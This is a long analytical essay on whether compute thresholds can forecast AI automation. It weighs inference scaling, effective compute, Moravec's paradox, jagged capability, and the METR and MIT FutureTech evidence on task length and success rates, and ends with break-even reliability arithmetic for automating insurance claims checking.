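*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows the size of the trade-off between training and run-time compute on GPQA Diamond. To score 70 percent, models with about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute needed 111,300 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), whereas models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Cutting training compute tenfold therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. The default in *GATE* is a much less favourable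 100 times.

The rate at which inference substitutes for training matters a great deal if a forecaster applies it over a long range. In the standard example, a 10³² FLOP training run with the maximum extra inference can do tasks with thresholds up to 3.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At MIRI's rate, the same extra inference would be equivalent to about 20,000 times more training, which is enough to pass 10³⁶ FLOP and automate everything. One test is not enough evidence for that conclusion, and MIRI notes that inference can substitute for training only within limits.

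The rate also differs between tasks. Picking the best of 100 answers works especially well when a computer can check each one, as with many programming problems. It helps less with a disputed insurance claim, where recognizing the right decision may be as hard as reaching it. *GATE* applies one rate to every task, although Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give a precise general figure because techniques and domains vary so much.

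It also matters who pays for the inference and how often. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers in ordinary use from inference inside the developer's own training programme. If a model reasons at length to produce training data for its successor, the developer pays once and every user of the successor benefits. If a model has to reason at length about each insurance claim, the insurer pays every time. Adding both kinds of inference into one total hides this difference in the cost of spreading an ability.

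Even a count of the FLOP available for inference can understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while the computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 2.6-fold.

### Counting better software as more compute

Effective compute deals with the GPT-5 problem by treating better methods as extra compute. This is reasonable because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *GATE* cites studies in which that compute halved every eight to 16 months in image recognition or language modelling. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls faster, about sixfold each year. Their estimate depends heavily on how steeply capability rises with compute, which they could measure in only three families of Llama models, and the plausible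 range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

On their average slope, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is worth about 28 times more effective compute. Forecasters can only get that figure by observing that GPT-5 is better and converting the improvement into compute, so effective compute measured this way necessarily tracks a model's overall capability. They can test the idea by measuring the same software gain on different tasks, because the gain should be the same on all of them. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods saved a factor of ten in pre-training on average, but warns that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

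GPT-4.5 also shows that software gains don't reach every model equally. It used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which should have added 0.39 to its capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that software progress adds 0.3 a year, so nearly two years of it should have added more than 0.5 on top. The actual total gain was 0.49. Their estimate is uncertain (0.1 to 0.5 a year), so the shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks, but a likely reason for it is that much of the recent progress came from reasoning methods, which GPT-4.5 didn't use.

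Epoch AI acknowledges these weaknesses. *GATE* cannot represent an improvement that cuts compute by a factor of two in a small model and a factor of ten in a large one, though Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether this happens. It also does not distinguish calculations that thousands of chips can share from those that must happen in sequence, and the sequential ones could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP.

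In the interview, Erdil was also unsure more generally whether progress in language models brings full automation closer at the rate researchers measure, which he put at about threefold a year. He pointed out that chess programs improved quickly in the 1990s without bringing anyone much closer to general intelligence. Progress toward full automation can't have continued at a threefold rate for long. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP with today's methods, 35 years of threefold progress would mean it took about 5 × 10⁵² FLOP with the methods of 1990, far more than Erdil thinks evolution used to produce the human brain. He suggests that software has improved this fast only since about 2012, when developers also began to increase compute quickly, perhaps because they needed the compute for experiments. If so, software progress will slow when the growth of compute does.

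A single measure of compute works worst when a new method makes some tasks possible and does nothing for others. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations of *GATE* and says that too little is known about such breakthroughs to model them separately. Suppose the largest training run is 10³² FLOP and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, claims checking needs 10³⁴ FLOP, and contract negotiation needs 10³⁵. A new method then cuts the requirement for claims checking to 10³² but doesn't change the one for negotiation, so AI can check claims immediately and negotiate contracts in six years. A forecaster who counts the method as a hundredfold gain in software will expect AI to negotiate contracts in two years, four years too early. A forecaster who ignores the method because it isn't a general improvement will expect AI to check claims in four years, although it already can.

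## Can tasks be ranked by the compute they need?

A method that helps AI with only one of two tasks can change which one AI learns first. Threshold models rule this out because they rank tasks in a fixed order. Forecasters seldom specify that order. The best-known argument that such an order exists comes from robotics.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford discovered this in the early 1970s, when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, but even the best programs for controlling a robot could need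 hours to locate a handful of toy blocks and lift them, and frequently didn't manage it at all. By 1991, desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People overlook how good they are at seeing because everyone else is good at it too.

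This explanation implies that tasks can be ranked by compute. To match people at a task, a machine needs roughly the brain's computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the brain uses it on the task. In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that matching human behaviour as a whole would take about 100 million MIPS. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, which suggested to Moravec that Kasparov's brain worked at a thirtieth of its potential at chess. People do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency of about one in 10¹⁴, so almost any computer beats them.

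In Moravec's flood metaphor, the water is level, and tasks lie at different heights only because human abilities are uneven. He wrote that the potential of computers "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks", while people are strong only at what long mattered for survival. A threshold model needs a single level of compute that applies to every task and a fixed order of tasks, which Moravec's picture provides because human evolution is already over.

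### Erdil's version

How long ago a skill evolved can't alone explain the order in which tasks are automated. Basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) therefore bases the argument on what is known about the brain instead.

He began by comparing how much information the brain and the genome can store. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each holds one byte, the brain stores 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less, and people share a significant part of it with plants. Genes therefore can't specify the brain's connections, only a general design, a way of learning and some instincts. On this view, evolution improved the design of a network that each person then trains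 from birth.

Next, he estimated how much compute that training takes. Each synapse fires one to 100 times a second, so the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, which brings the total to 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson's best guess for all cognitive tasks, 10³⁶ FLOP, is 10¹¹ to 10¹³ times as much, so he is in effect assuming that the methods of 2020 were that much less efficient than the brain at the hardest tasks.

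According to Erdil, the leading AI systems already used at least as much compute as the brain and far more data by late 2024. They still couldn't do everything people can, so the brain must have better algorithms for some skills. It doesn't have better algorithms for every skill, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer difficult questions about them, which no person can do.

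Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best for skills that are old enough for natural selection to have had time to improve them, and that helped people survive and reproduce when they were better at them. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it is little use in a species whose other members are bad at it, so for most of its history there was little pressure to improve. Human reasoning is too new. AI should therefore match people soonest at skills that natural selection has hardly improved, especially where AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

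Nobody can observe past selection directly, so Erdil suggests inferring it from how much people differ in ability, since long selection makes people alike. No one's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the rest, so they see chess as harder than talking, and talking as harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the opposite. If the best performers are still far better than the median after equal training, he takes that as a sign that AI will automate the task early.

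### How the predicted order has held up

In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to partly or fully automate four kinds of work early: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it needs dexterity. He didn't extend this to everyone who works in person, since teachers and pharmacists don't need unusual perception or fine movement.

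The results of 2025 and 2026 broadly fit his list for science and software. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, where specialists score about 81 percent, but the test rewards broad knowledge more than the ability to do research. In software, Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR developed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI works alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56 percent by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI had not taken over the work of plumbers and mechanics.

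This supports the theory less than it seems to. AI was already speeding up programmers in 2023, so extending that trend would have put software near the top of the list without considering evolution. Physical work could also come last for reasons unrelated to natural selection, such as a shortage of recorded movement to train on. The predictions about art and management would test the theory better, but they are hard to score. Erdil exempts art for which buyers want a human artist. He also expects managers to keep their positions for social and legal reasons and become much more productive, so there would be no clear moment when AI takes over the task.

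His list also doesn't follow from the evolutionary argument alone. Erdil thinks the gap between typical and best performers is larger in management than in software engineering, which by itself would put management first in his order. He is more confident about software because programmers have left a huge public record of their work, whereas data on running a company is scarce. Developers can't change evolutionary history, but they can collect, buy or generate data, so a task's place in Erdil's order depends partly on their decisions.

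### Did anyone test the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. To do so, he writes, researchers would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on the sample. A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, and he thinks AI researchers consider only two of these four combinations.

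| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and AI, and these attract little notice. Few serious researchers work on problems that are hard for both. Most attention goes to tasks that are easy for only one of them, such as soccer, which is easy for people and a good test of AI progress, and web search, which is easy for AI and useful. Looking only at these tasks, one finds that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. Narayanan concludes that this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, reflects what researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict what AI will do next.

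Erdil can answer much of this. He doesn't claim that human and AI difficulty are opposites, and he explicitly rejects the view that they are unrelated. Forecasters of automation also have a reason to ignore most of the tasks Narayanan puts back into the sample, because they study tasks that people still do for pay. Software already does the tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, and nobody is paid for tasks that neither can do, such as reading undeciphered scripts.

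Tic-tac-toe is a bigger problem for Erdil's indirect sign. Almost every adult plays it perfectly, so the best players are no better than the median, and his rule implies that it should be hard for AI. A small gap between people can mean that evolution has perfected a skill or that the task is too simple for anyone to stand out. Much routine office work may be simple in this way. If experienced clerks all check insurance claims about equally well, the rule would predict late automation for a task that may be easy for AI. Erdil says the sign doesn't always work and treats it as one among many, but no one has measured how often it fails.

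Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks in a given order. Such programs succeed in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but fail in open ones such as law, where reasoning needs common sense. Under Moravec's paradox, common sense is one of the things that are hard for AI. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that AI could learn without the evolutionarily older abilities it depends on.

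Erdil's argument doesn't depend on STRIPS, and he limits his prediction to the "abstract reasoning parts" of research. But if those parts can't be separated from the rest, AI won't automate research much earlier than anything else. Progress in mathematics can't settle this, because a proof can be checked step by step. Narayanan himself suggests that AI improves quickly where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess but not in legal argument.

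Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people once cited as a case of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, AI became much better at recognising objects. He points out that researchers had mostly worked out the ideas behind this in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but progress had to wait until they used graphics chips. So the paradox was a poor guide to which problem would stay hard. The case still supports the more basic claim that compute determines when AI acquires an ability.

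### Does a common factor imply a common order?

Tasks could have a fixed order even if neither evolution nor anything else explained it. Researchers have looked for a single dimension of ability in AI benchmark scores, much as psychologists did in people's test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

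Epoch AI found a strong common factor in AI models' test results too, with positive weights of similar size on tests as different as science questions, programming and computer-aided design. The second dimension, "Claudiness", was only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and any further dimensions looked like noise. Some of the agreement between tests comes from comparing models released years apart, and Epoch AI warns that results on two tests might not match for models released within a year or so of each other.

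Benchmark scores can also share a common factor without the tasks having a fixed order of difficulty. Suppose three generations of a model handle 50, 60 and 90 percent of insurance claims correctly, and succeed in 40, 70 and 80 percent of contract negotiations. Both tests rank the generations identically, so their rank correlation is perfect. Yet the first and third generations are better at claims, while the second is better at negotiation. If a company requires a success rate of 45 percent, AI takes over claims first, but if it requires 65 percent, AI takes over negotiation first. Correlations between benchmarks show that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, but a threshold model also requires the same tasks to be harder for every AI model.

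A single score can't describe how people compare with AI models, because the average person can be above a model on one test and below it on another. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Many models have done well on GPQA Diamond and badly on the puzzles, although by mid-2026 the best had probably overtaken the average person on the puzzles too. This doesn't rule out a threshold model, which needs only the compute at which AI reaches the human standard on each task. But forecasters can't work out those amounts from how hard people find the tasks.

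### Jagged capability

Researchers call AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses jagged capability. The term comes largely from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI and the others used GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work.

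The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Consultants regularly do this kind of task, but the researchers had chosen it to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, 84 percent of consultants got the answer right, compared with 71 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. The answers written with GPT-4 were rated as more coherent on average, even though they were more often wrong.

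Because the researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. It also measured people using AI, not AI working alone. More importantly, a jagged frontier at one moment is compatible with a fixed order. Compute may have crossed the thresholds for some tasks and not others, and consultants can't tell which. GPT-4's successors could still have acquired the missing abilities in the sequence that a threshold model assumes.

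Differences between models are harder to reconcile with that sequence. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 variants of 19 models on 155 open scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model had to keep producing ideas until one made too little sense or was too similar to an earlier one, with another AI model helping to judge. The number of ideas a model produced correlated at 0.76 with the number it produced on general questions. But the two tests ranked the models differently, with Anthropic's doing relatively well on science and OpenAI's on general questions.

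The models had different strengths within science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, was best at neuroscience and weaker at fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong on condensed matter physics and weaker on nanoscience. If models differed only in effective compute, the same subjects should be difficult for all of them. Combinations of models also produced more ideas than any one model. This suggests that the weaker models contributed ideas of their own, although some combinations also used more inference.

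Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger models vary more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and few on others. This is weaker evidence because the count has no upper limit, so its range tends to widen as the average rises, even if a model's relative strengths stay the same. The test also counts ideas without checking whether any would work, and it mostly covers models from 2025 or earlier. McKenzie and colleagues, cited in the paper's review of earlier work, found a more direct problem for thresholds, which is that larger models can do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. While that pattern continues, more compute moves the model further from the threshold.

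Jaggedness can also occur within what a forecaster counts as one task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes AI as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error that users can't easily see. A model might handle ordinary car insurance claims almost perfectly but regularly get claims involving a leased car wrong. A ranking of whole tasks gives claims checking a single place, even though claims involving leased cars may need much more compute. Splitting tasks as finely as Korinek and Suh do would solve this in principle, but no one could ever measure the thresholds for all the resulting tasks.

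### If developers choose the order

Models may have different profiles because their developers trained them differently. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu (2026) uses a mathematical model that treats training as a limited budget of adjustments spread across many abilities. If the adjustments stay concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven. More training towards the same narrow goal need not even out the gains, but training aimed at the neglected abilities can revive them. Shu presents these results as predictions for others to test.

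In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks, steady growth in compute lets AI automate the last 80 at a rate of ten a year. Suppose instead that training programmes, rather than compute, limit automation. Each task needs its own programme, and developers can run ten a year. AI again automates ten tasks a year, so the record would look the same in both worlds. If compute started growing twice as fast, the threshold model would predict 20 tasks a year and full automation in four years. In the second world, full automation would still take eight years unless developers also paid for more programmes. This second world is the "contingent" one that Epoch AI describes.

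Other results barely depend on the order in which tasks are automated. In *GATE*, total output depends mainly on how many tasks AI can do, so training AI for negotiation before claims checking changes output little if the number of tasks stays the same.

The order in which tasks are automated matters much more for workers. When Korinek and Suh limit the complexity of the tasks each worker can manage, they assume that the tasks hardest for AI are also the ones the fewest people can do. If Erdil is right, the last tasks AI automates include many that most people do about equally well, and a displaced mathematician might lose more than a displaced cleaner.

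The order in which tasks are automated also affects how fast AI improves, because in Davidson's simulation, AI that does software and hardware research speeds up every later training run. AI developers have an obvious reason to automate their own research first, wherever it falls in a general ranking of tasks. If they can do this by training AI specifically for research, the acceleration begins earlier than Davidson's thresholds imply, perhaps before AI can do many jobs that look easier but that no developer has prioritised.

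## Does AI's success at a task jump or climb?

A threshold model also assumes that each task switches from unautomated to automated at a single point, whatever order AI acquires tasks in. Researchers can test this by measuring how fast AI's success rate rises as models improve. The success rate is the share of attempts in which people can use the output without changes.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, which makes them hard to predict from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of the jumps may come from how researchers score the models.

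Suppose that checking an insurance claim takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the result. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, the share of claims it gets entirely right rises from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. Scoring whole claims instead of single steps can therefore make slow progress look like a jump. That jump can still matter for automation, because an insurer needs the whole claim checked correctly. Two research groups have since measured success at whole tasks, with very different results.

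### Waves and tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) describe two shapes that AI progress could take in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They plot AI's success rate on tasks against how long the tasks take people.

In a crashing wave, the curve of AI's success rate against task length is steep. AI nearly always succeeds on tasks shorter than some length and nearly always fails on much longer ones. A better model shifts the curve toward longer tasks, so tasks in a narrow band of lengths go from almost certain failure to almost certain success while the rest hardly change. In a rising tide, the curve is shallow, and a better model raises the success rate by a similar amount at every length.

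The wave is closer to what a threshold model assumes, with task length standing in for compute, but it still isn't instant. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes the surge as going from almost no success to almost complete success within a few years.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The evidence for waves comes from METR's work on time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds or less, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

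Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

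where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50 percent. That happens when t equals h, so h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50 percent time horizon. The other number, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model fails about half of the 12-hour tasks and some much shorter ones. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

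### Asking workers to rate the output

Mertens and colleagues started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to pick those on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. That left 11,768 tasks, or about 63 percent. GPT-5 then wrote realistic cases of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The published results cover 12,078 cases of 6,648 tasks.

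Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each case. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the case was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated all five answers. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

The raters gave more than 60,000 scores from 1 to 9, judging each answer by how they thought a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo most or all of the work. A score of 4 to 6 means the answer is useful with edits, which is augmentation rather than automation. Answers that score 7 or more are usable without edits. A 7 is barely good enough, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. In one case, the task was to produce three handwritten restaurant bills for a table of five, with different taxes on food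 and alcohol. A model that did badly put the full price of a plate of calamari on two of the bills instead of splitting it between them.

Overall, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Among the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

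Success hardly depended on task length. Each tenfold increase lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, and in half of the 22 groups of occupations the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Success ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. IBM's *AI's advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* describes an earlier version of the study, which had about 17,000 ratings and found the same pattern.

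### How different the curves are

Mertens and colleagues also refitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own slope of −0.27. If AI succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time, its odds of success are 1.5 to 1. With a slope of −0.27, a tenfold increase in task length multiplies those odds by 0.76, and the success rate falls to about 53 percent. With a slope of −1.08, the odds fall to about a third of their original value, and the success rate drops to about 34 percent.

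For a single model, METR's curve is even steeper. If the 80 percent horizon is five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, the slope is about −2, and success falls from 60 percent to about 17 percent on a task ten times as long. The refit is probably shallower because it mixes models with very different horizons.

The slopes also affect how long AI takes to go from rarely to usually succeeding at a group of tasks. If AI now succeeds 20 percent of the time on tasks of a given length, then on METR's curve it reaches 80 percent once the horizon has grown about 25-fold, which takes 2.7 years if the horizon doubles every seven months. Progress was faster after the 2025 paper. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, and at that pace the rise from 20 to 80 percent takes about 16 months. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of success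 rise by about 0.41 a year for the best models. On that trend, the same rise takes almost seven years.

So neither group found that AI's success at a task jumps. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks, AI takes over ten tasks a year, each of them instantly. If ten tasks a year instead began to climb from 20 to 80 percent success, METR's figures imply that between 13 and 27 tasks would be partway at any time. With the slower climb, nearly 70 would be.

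A shallow curve can also make progress look faster than it is. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, raising success on ten-hour tasks from 53 to 60 percent makes the task length at which AI succeeds 60 percent of the time ten times longer. That length doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's seven months, while the success rate rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate. If the trend continues, they expect models to produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound, since growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow.

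### Bigger models and newer models

Forecasters who use effective compute treat a larger training run and better software as interchangeable. Mertens and colleagues compared the effects of model size and release date and found that the two moved the curve in different ways.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable values set in training, did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. On the fitted curves, large models succeed at 74 percent of five-minute tasks and small models at 65 percent, while on 40-hour tasks the rates are 55 and 50 percent. Newer models did better than older ones at every task length. Models from 2025 succeed at 72 percent of five-minute tasks and 56 percent of 40-hour tasks, compared with 65 and 47 percent for models from 2023 and 2024. The effects of model size and year still differed when the researchers estimated them together.

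Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks need extra training in how to combine shorter ones. If so, making models larger without changing their training will raise success rates much faster on short tasks than on long ones. A forecaster who sets thresholds from the gains on short tasks would then predict the automation of long tasks too early, unless training methods also improve. The evidence on size is rough, though, because the researchers had to rely on estimates of model size, which is only loosely related to training compute.

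METR's data are consistent with the finding about newer models. When METR tried different ways of fitting its curves in March, the version that gave every model the same slope best predicted success on unseen tasks. In that version, a newer model's curve has the same shape but is further to the right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. So the two groups agree that the steepness of the curve changes little as models improve, but disagree about how steep it is.

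### Why the results disagree

METR's shortest tasks take a second, whereas most of the MIT tasks take people between one and ten hours. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99, so near-certain successes on very easy tasks don't seem to explain much of the curve's steepness. In METR's analysis, easy tasks flattened the curve because models occasionally failed them. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its fitted curve would have been steeper and its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, even though it would have done better.

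Bad estimates of task length would also flatten a curve, because they mix long tasks with short ones. The MIT raters guessed how long each case would take, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as −1.08. METR found that 80 percent of its own researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the best available figure, which suggests a typical error of about a factor of two. Unless the MIT raters were much worse at estimating, their errors explain only part of the difference. METR's lengths aren't exact either, since the larger task set that METR (2026) now uses has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and human completion times were available for only five of them.

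Combining models of different ability in one curve can hide steep curves for individual models. But Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each model, and even the steeper ones were much flatter than METR's. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite right answers, while much office work is open-ended.

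The measured horizon depends on the kind of work. METR's horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI notes that the same method applied to chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Even within software, the curve of success against task length can be flat. METR reports that on a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't predict whether AI succeeded.

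But occupation alone can't account for the gap. In the MIT data, the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. The way the researchers set and marked the tasks is a more likely explanation. Each MIT case had to fit into about 150 words, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. But Mertens and colleagues point out that a word limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84 percent of answers were under 600 words.

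But the format may also have made the long tasks easier than they are at work. In one case that would take a person a week, the model has to describe a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. At a real company, someone would have to talk to managers and the union, revise the budget and persuade people to take part. In the test, a sensible outline could earn a 7. The restaurant bill takes five minutes, and a wrong total is easy to spot. If raters judged short tasks by exact results and long ones by whether a plan sounded reasonable, the curve would be flatter than it should be. To test this, raters could score the finished product of a week's work instead of a description of it.

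Other features of the study affect the overall success rate more than they affect the slope. The study first used GPT-4 to remove tasks it rated as unlikely to benefit much from AI, so the 60 percent success rate doesn't apply to all work. Each case also included the information needed to do it, which real tasks often don't. For example, Epoch AI notes that AI may write emails well but not know what the sender and recipient discussed last week. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Davidson's report, and an unnamed technology company funded the study.

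### Abrupt parts again

A shallow curve shows only that a task's length is a weak predictor of whether AI can do it, not that AI improves gradually at each task. If sharp thresholds for single cases had little to do with length, they could add up to the same curve, just as they add up to a smooth total for a whole economy. The MIT data can't rule this out, because each model answered each case only once.

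METR had each model try each task several times, so Nguyen and Fithian could check how consistent a model's results were on the same task. If only a task's length mattered, about 60 percent of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent. Much of METR's smooth curve therefore comes from mixing tasks that a model can nearly always do with tasks that it nearly always fails.

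Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI, METR tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. A rise in the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Length still predicts success well over the whole range of METR's tasks. The similar difficulty of these short tasks can't explain the MIT result, because most of the MIT tasks take longer than 30 minutes.

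This gives threshold models some support, but only for very narrow tasks. A METR task is one specific problem with fixed instructions, whereas claims checking covers many kinds of claim. AI's success rate on claims checking climbs as AI goes from failing to succeeding on more of these kinds. The insurer could hand over one kind at a time if it knew which kinds AI could check. Otherwise, the clerks would still have to look at every claim.

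## How reliable must AI be before it takes over a task?

Replacing clerks with an AI system that can check insurance claims saves an insurer money only if the AI's mistakes cost less than the clerks do. More compute may make those mistakes less frequent, but it doesn't change the cost of each wrong payment.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a clerk costs $100 per claim and never makes a mistake. AI costs $2 per claim and fails with probability q, and each failure costs the insurer L dollars. On average, AI is cheaper when

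2 + q × L < 100

If a wrong decision on a minor car claim costs $1,000, AI needs a success rate of at least 90.2 percent. If a wrong decision on a house fire costs $100,000, it needs at least 99.902 percent. Claims checking therefore has at least two thresholds. Cheaper AI hardly helps with the house fires, because even free AI would need a success rate of 99.9 percent.

Real clerks make mistakes too. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If the clerk gets one claim in 200 wrong, and those mistakes cost as much as the AI's, the required success rate for house fires falls to 99.4 percent, while the rate for car claims stays close to 90 percent. AI has to be about as accurate as the clerk when a mistake costs far more than the $98 saved on each claim, as with house fires. For car claims, it can take over while making about 20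 times as many mistakes as the clerk.

AI's mistakes may also do more damage than a clerk's. A clerk who misreads a policy affects only the claims they handle, whereas AI may repeat the mistake on thousands of claims before anyone notices.

Even if a forecaster treated car claims and house fires as separate tasks, their thresholds would still change for reasons unrelated to AI. AI would need a success rate of only 80 percent on car claims if the clerk's cost doubled to $200, but 95 percent if a court ruling instead doubled the cost of a wrong decision.

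### The cost of checking

The insurer can also have a clerk look over the AI's decisions before any money goes out. Suppose this costs $30 per claim and catches 95 percent of the failures, and the clerk then redoes those claims for $100 each. The average cost of a claim is 2 + 30 + q × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × L), which gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a failure | Success rate at which AI with checking beats the clerk | Success rate at which AI without checking becomes cheapest |
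|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 53 percent | 96.5 percent |
| $100,000 | 98.7 percent | 99.97 percent |

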